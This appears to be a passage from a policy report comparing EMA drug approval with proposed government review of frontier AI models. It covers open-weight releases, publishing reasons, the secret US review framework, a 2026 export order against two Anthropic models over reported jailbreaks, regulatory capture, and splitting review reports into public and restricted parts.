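Let *q* be the probability that later evidence shows a model to be unacceptable, and *h* the harm it would cause each month in that case. If the regulator can shut the model down after *T* months, the expected harm is about *q* × *h* × *T*. If the weights are published, nobody can shut the model down, so *T* becomes the time for which it remains useful to attackers. If a regulator could shut a model down after 3 months, but attackers would find it useful for 36, publishing the weights would make the expected harm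 twelve times as large. Conditional approval requires that somebody can withdraw the product, so published weights should not be eligible for it. The developer could first offer the model through its servers, complete the studies, and then apply separately to publish the weights.

Developers of open models would reply that a rival will soon publish something just as capable. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap held for dangerous skills, blocking one developer's release would delay attackers by only about three months. But every developer could make the same argument about the others, and a regulator that accepted it would have to let them all publish. The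 argument is stronger when the rival is outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

Three months is also shorter than the four-month trial in the example. By the time the committee knew whether to let more people use the hosted model, anyone might be able to download an equivalent. The most useful obligations therefore give defenders something to act on in the first weeks, such as a list of the weaknesses the model has found and who has repaired them.

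## Published reasons and the final decision

The EMA publishes most of its reasoning about a medicine, including its reasons for recommending refusal. A review body for AI could not be quite as open, because a full account of how its testers broke a safeguard would help others break it. But the US government has kept even the rules of its review secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats all developers the same way.

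### What the EMA publishes

The main document is the European public assessment report. EU law requires the EMA to publish the CHMP's assessment of each authorised medicine and the reasons for its opinion, after deleting commercially confidential information. The report covers the trials, the doubts about them and the balance of benefits and risks. Any dissenting opinions appear with it, according to the EMA. The agency also publishes a plain-language summary and the committee's minutes.

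When a company withdraws an application, the EMA publishes the company's withdrawal letter and explains what the committee thought of the medicine at that point. Companies withdraw more applications than the committee refuses, so the public would otherwise learn little about many of the weakest ones. The FDA long kept its rejection letters confidential and began to publish them in bulk only in 2025.

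The public report presents the committee's merged assessment but not the two teams' separate day 80 reports, so readers cannot see where the teams initially disagreed. An AI review body should publish such disagreements so readers can see how much a result depended on the tester.

Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA also publishes the clinical data behind its opinion. These include the company's summaries and its full trial reports, with the protocols and statistical methods, but not individual patients' records. Anyone can read them online after registering, and researchers can download them for non-commercial use.

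The company proposes what to black out, and the EMA decides. The EMA must protect details that could identify patients. It may also black out commercially confidential information, meaning non-public facts whose release could harm the company's legitimate economic interests. Trial results generally do not qualify. PTC Therapeutics tested a similar limit under a separate law on access to documents when it sued to stop the EMA releasing a trial report on Translarna. PTC lost in the Court of Justice in January 2020 because it had not shown how releasing particular passages would harm it.

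This openness takes a lot of staff time. The EMA suspended publication under the policy in 2018, when Brexit forced it to leave London. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines but did not resume publication for other new medicines until 2023.

### From the opinion to the Commission's decision

The CHMP's opinion has no legal force until the Commission acts on it. The Commission drafts a decision and consults a committee of member-state representatives, which is separate from the CHMP. This stage can take up to 67 days. If an important new scientific question comes up, the Commission can send the opinion back to the EMA. In January 2025, for example, the Commission asked the CHMP to consider new safety information on lecanemab. The CHMP upheld its positive opinion, and the Commission authorised the drug in April.

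The Commission almost always follows the CHMP's opinion. If it does not, it must attach a detailed explanation. In the 2002 Artegodan case, the court now called the General Court ruled that this explanation must meet the same scientific standard as the opinion. The CHMP recommended approving Orphacol, a treatment for a rare liver disorder, in 2010, but the Commission refused in 2012 because it thought the company's evidence, drawn mainly from published studies and hospital use, did not meet the legal requirements. The General Court annulled the refusal in July 2013, and the Commission authorised Orphacol that September.

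A company has about two months to challenge a decision in the General Court. The judges check whether the procedure was fair, the facts are right and the reasons connect the evidence to the conclusion, but they do not repeat the scientific assessment.

A 67-day decision stage would last more than twice as long as the 30 days that the US order allows for government access. The authority deciding on AI models would therefore have to follow the assessment as it happened and act within days of the opinion. It could still keep the requirement to explain in writing any departure from the opinion.

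### What the Scientific Panel must publish

Under the EU's AI rules, too, the Scientific Panel advises and the Commission decides. Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish opinions and recommendations "without undue delay". The secretariat may withhold them where publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union".

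The last exception has no equivalent in Policy 0070, and the regulation does not define it. It could reasonably cover a weakness in Europe's power grids, but it might also cover an embarrassing finding about a European developer that the Commission hopes will compete with American companies.

It is unclear whether the duty applies to a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a model, because the text mentions only opinions and recommendations. The regulation does not require the AI Office to publish its reasons for closing an alert. If the Office refuses a rapporteur's request for a developer's documents, it must give the panel its reasons and report regularly to the AI Board, but it does not have to tell the public.

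Dissent on the panel could also be hard to see. The panel's rules of procedure may allow votes by "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless a member objects in time, and the regulation does not require the panel to publish minority views. The panel could fix this in its rules, which it adopts by simple majority with the secretariat's agreement.

Hearings give the panel one useful way to work in public. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with developers, researchers or other interested groups, and the secretariat must publish who took part and the hearing's conclusions.

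### A seven-page framework that few people have read

The White House finished its framework for reviewing covered frontier models by its deadline of 1 August 2026 but did not publish it. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with some smaller companies.

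Most small and open-source developers were apparently not there. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations of the left and right that asked the White House to publish the framework's text. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. A start-up can hardly decide whether to join a voluntary scheme without knowing its terms.

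Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to federal records. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first release contained 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

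On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. It did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of what these records are comes from a little-known website, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and index:

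| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft executive order, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" may have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The dates suggest officials began clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. The text was still secret in early November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

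The government gives several grounds for secrecy, including national security, the confidentiality of internal legal advice, and the protection of customer lists that developers supplied. Protecting customer lists is a plausible reason to withhold the 28 messages, because a power company may not want attackers to know that it is repairing its systems, but it does not obviously apply to the framework. The White House has also argued that it need not broadcast information just because it is unclassified, according to TechRadar.

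Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that the government may have good reasons to classify the test questions but sees none for hiding how the programme works. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) quotes him and Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request for the text. The EMA already works as Chilson suggests. It keeps some evidence confidential, but any company can look up the day each report is due.

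### The June order on Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the company therefore switched the models off for every customer late that night.

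The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, officials probably issued the order because they were worried about reported "jailbreaks", methods of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too.

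According to Just Security, the department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about computer chips for China, but the breadth of this order is unprecedented in Just Security's view. The Act also exempts the department's decisions from most of the court review that US agencies ordinarily face, though a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional.

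In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, his letter referred to the department's export control bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. The German broadcaster DW cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Anthropic's commitments included looking for and dealing with security risks and cooperating with the government. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, in what *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls a "fragile truce".

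The order may have been justified. If officials had learned of a serious jailbreak, they could not have waited a year for a committee. EU countries can also suspend a medicine within days, but the PRAC then reviews the case and the EMA publishes the outcome. No similar review or published outcome followed in June, so other developers could not tell which weakness would lead to an order against them or what they would have to fix.

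### The danger of capture and retaliation

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the June order shows what happens when officials can decide which models are safe enough to release. It expects the industry to gain influence over such officials, and politicians to use them against companies they dislike. It thinks retaliation is especially likely in AI because people use models to produce speech. Cato also objects that the jailbreak claims came from another private company, and that the government relied on verbal evidence without a report from experts.

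Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Protect Democracy accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how their technology could be used. None of this proves that the June order was politically motivated, but the government cannot easily rebut the suspicion without published reasons.

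Capture leads reviewers to approve products they should refuse, and retaliation leads them to block products that deserve approval. The EMA's safeguards do not work equally well against both.

Separating the opinion from the decision mainly helps against retaliation. If the Commission wanted to punish a drug company, it would first have to contradict the CHMP in writing, as it did with Orphacol. But the separation protects companies only if the scientists do not answer to the politicians who make the decision. Many different governments appoint the CHMP's members, while the American testers and decision-makers all belong to one executive branch. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff of the US testing centre CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office.

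Publishing reasons helps against both dangers. Suppose the Commerce Department had said that its testers got past Fable's safeguards within ten hours, and that this was its threshold for an order. Other testers could then have spent ten hours on each rival model and asked why the department had not restricted those that failed. They could also have criticised a lenient decision on a well-connected company's model. This check is weaker when the decisive evidence is secret, because officials can claim the evidence supports whatever they decided.

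Appeals protect the applicant but do little to prevent regulatory capture. A developer can appeal a refusal, but members of the public may have no right to challenge an approval that puts them at risk. EU courts are strict about who may sue, as an Italian patients' association found when it tried to challenge the refusal to renew Translarna's authorisation. An agency that is sued only by companies may become more lenient over time.

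An appeal must also be fast. An ordinary court case would have been pointless in June, because the restriction lasted 18 days. A developer would need a judge who could suspend a decision within days, as the President of the General Court did with the revocation of Ocaliva.

None of these safeguards covers how the reviewing body is funded. AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* warns that the FDA has to submit its budgets regularly to the companies whose fees pay for its reviews, which risks giving the industry leverage. A body that depended on fees from a handful of AI developers would be more exposed to this pressure. Legislators could reduce the risk by setting the fee in law, requiring payment whatever the committee decides, and funding part of the budget from taxes.

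Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but concedes that a vetting process established by Congress would have to publish its reasoning and allow criticism and appeal. It calls the present arrangement "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" and wants Congress to pass a law with clear limits. Its evidence from June is therefore stronger against secret discretion than against licensing.

A good review process would not stop a government from using other powers against a developer. The Commerce Department could have sent the same letter about a model that an independent committee had approved the week before. To prevent this, Congress would also have to restrict those powers, for example by requiring the department to publish new evidence within a few weeks of restricting an approved model.

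### Information as a benefit of approval

The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA offers a lesson in how to design regulation that produces information as well as stopping dangerous products. Its memo summarises a discussion among experts on drugs, medicine, law and AI, who did not agree on every point.

According to the AI Now Institute, much of the drug industry before the FDA was opaque in ways that resemble AI today. Once companies had to produce evidence to sell a drug, they invested in research and documentation, and a field of expertise developed to judge that evidence. The FDA also reorganises companies' internal documents for the public and maintains databases of trials and side effects. Requiring approval can bring about these changes because a regulator has the most leverage just before a product goes on sale.

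Doctors can then use this information to decide against prescribing a drug, and insurers can use it to decide against paying for one. The AI Now Institute calls this a second line of defence. For AI, a hospital choosing a model or an insurer pricing a cyber policy could provide a similar defence if they had reliable test results. Keeping records may also lead a developer to examine its own practices, and it gives investigators evidence to use if harm occurs later.

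Outsiders can use full trial data to check a drug's benefits, as they did with Tamiflu, a flu drug that governments had stockpiled for a pandemic. Researchers for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, obtained the complete trial reports, some of them from the EMA. They concluded in 2014 that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. They could not have done this analysis from the published articles alone.

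This benefit largely disappears if the regulator keeps the information to itself. CAISI reports its findings mainly to developers, so a hospital choosing between two models learns little from them. A secret review may still stop a dangerous release, but it does little to build the wider expertise that the AI Now Institute has in mind.

A disclosure law like California's provides some of the same information without a licence, but it does not let anyone return a weak report with questions and delay the release until the developer answers. Legislators who do not want licensing could let a reviewer delay a release until the file is complete, but not refuse it. This would provide much of the benefit the AI Now Institute describes and leave officials fewer ways to punish a developer. Officials could still abuse this power by asking endless questions, so it would need a time limit.

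### A report with a public part and a restricted part

Some findings about a model are dangerous to publish, which is seldom true of drug trial results. Readers could immediately do harm with a working jailbreak, an unpatched software vulnerability, or a model's detailed answers about making a pathogen. Test questions also need to stay secret while testers still use them.

A review body can usually publish a result without the method behind it. The table sketches how it could divide its report into public and restricted parts, and when it could release the restricted part.

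| Subject | Public part | Restricted part | Release of the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Version, safeguards, tools and permitted users | Training methods and internal design | After two years, unless the developer shows that release would still harm it |
| Capability tests | Type of task, number of attempts, results and uncertainty | Questions and run records | When testers retire the test |
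| Safeguard tests | Hours of expert effort and whether anyone got through | Successful prompts and methods | When they no longer work on any major model |
| Software weaknesses found | Number, severity and share repaired | Affected programs and attack code | After repair |
| Biological risk | Conclusion and the threshold used | Technical answers and graders' detailed comments | Possibly never |
| Opinion | Reasons, conditions, votes and named dissents | Passages that reveal restricted evidence | With that evidence |

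Even the public part could show attackers which product to try, for example if it included the fact that testers needed only 20 hours to break a safeguard. The committee should therefore require a repair before it approves the product, and publish the figure afterwards.

The developer could propose deletions, as drug companies do under Policy 0070, but the review body should decide on them. It should mark each deletion with a reason, such as a trade secret or a security risk, and say whether the conclusion depends on the deleted material. Readers would then know how far they had to rely on the committee's judgement. Every voting committee member, the developer, the deciding authority and any court hearing an appeal would need access to the deleted material.

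The public part should come out on the day of the decision. A report published three months later would often describe a model the developer had already replaced. In an emergency, a single page might be enough at first. In June, the Commerce Department could have said what kind of misuse it feared, how serious the jailbreak was, whether it had tested other companies' models, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Those four facts would have helped an attacker very little.
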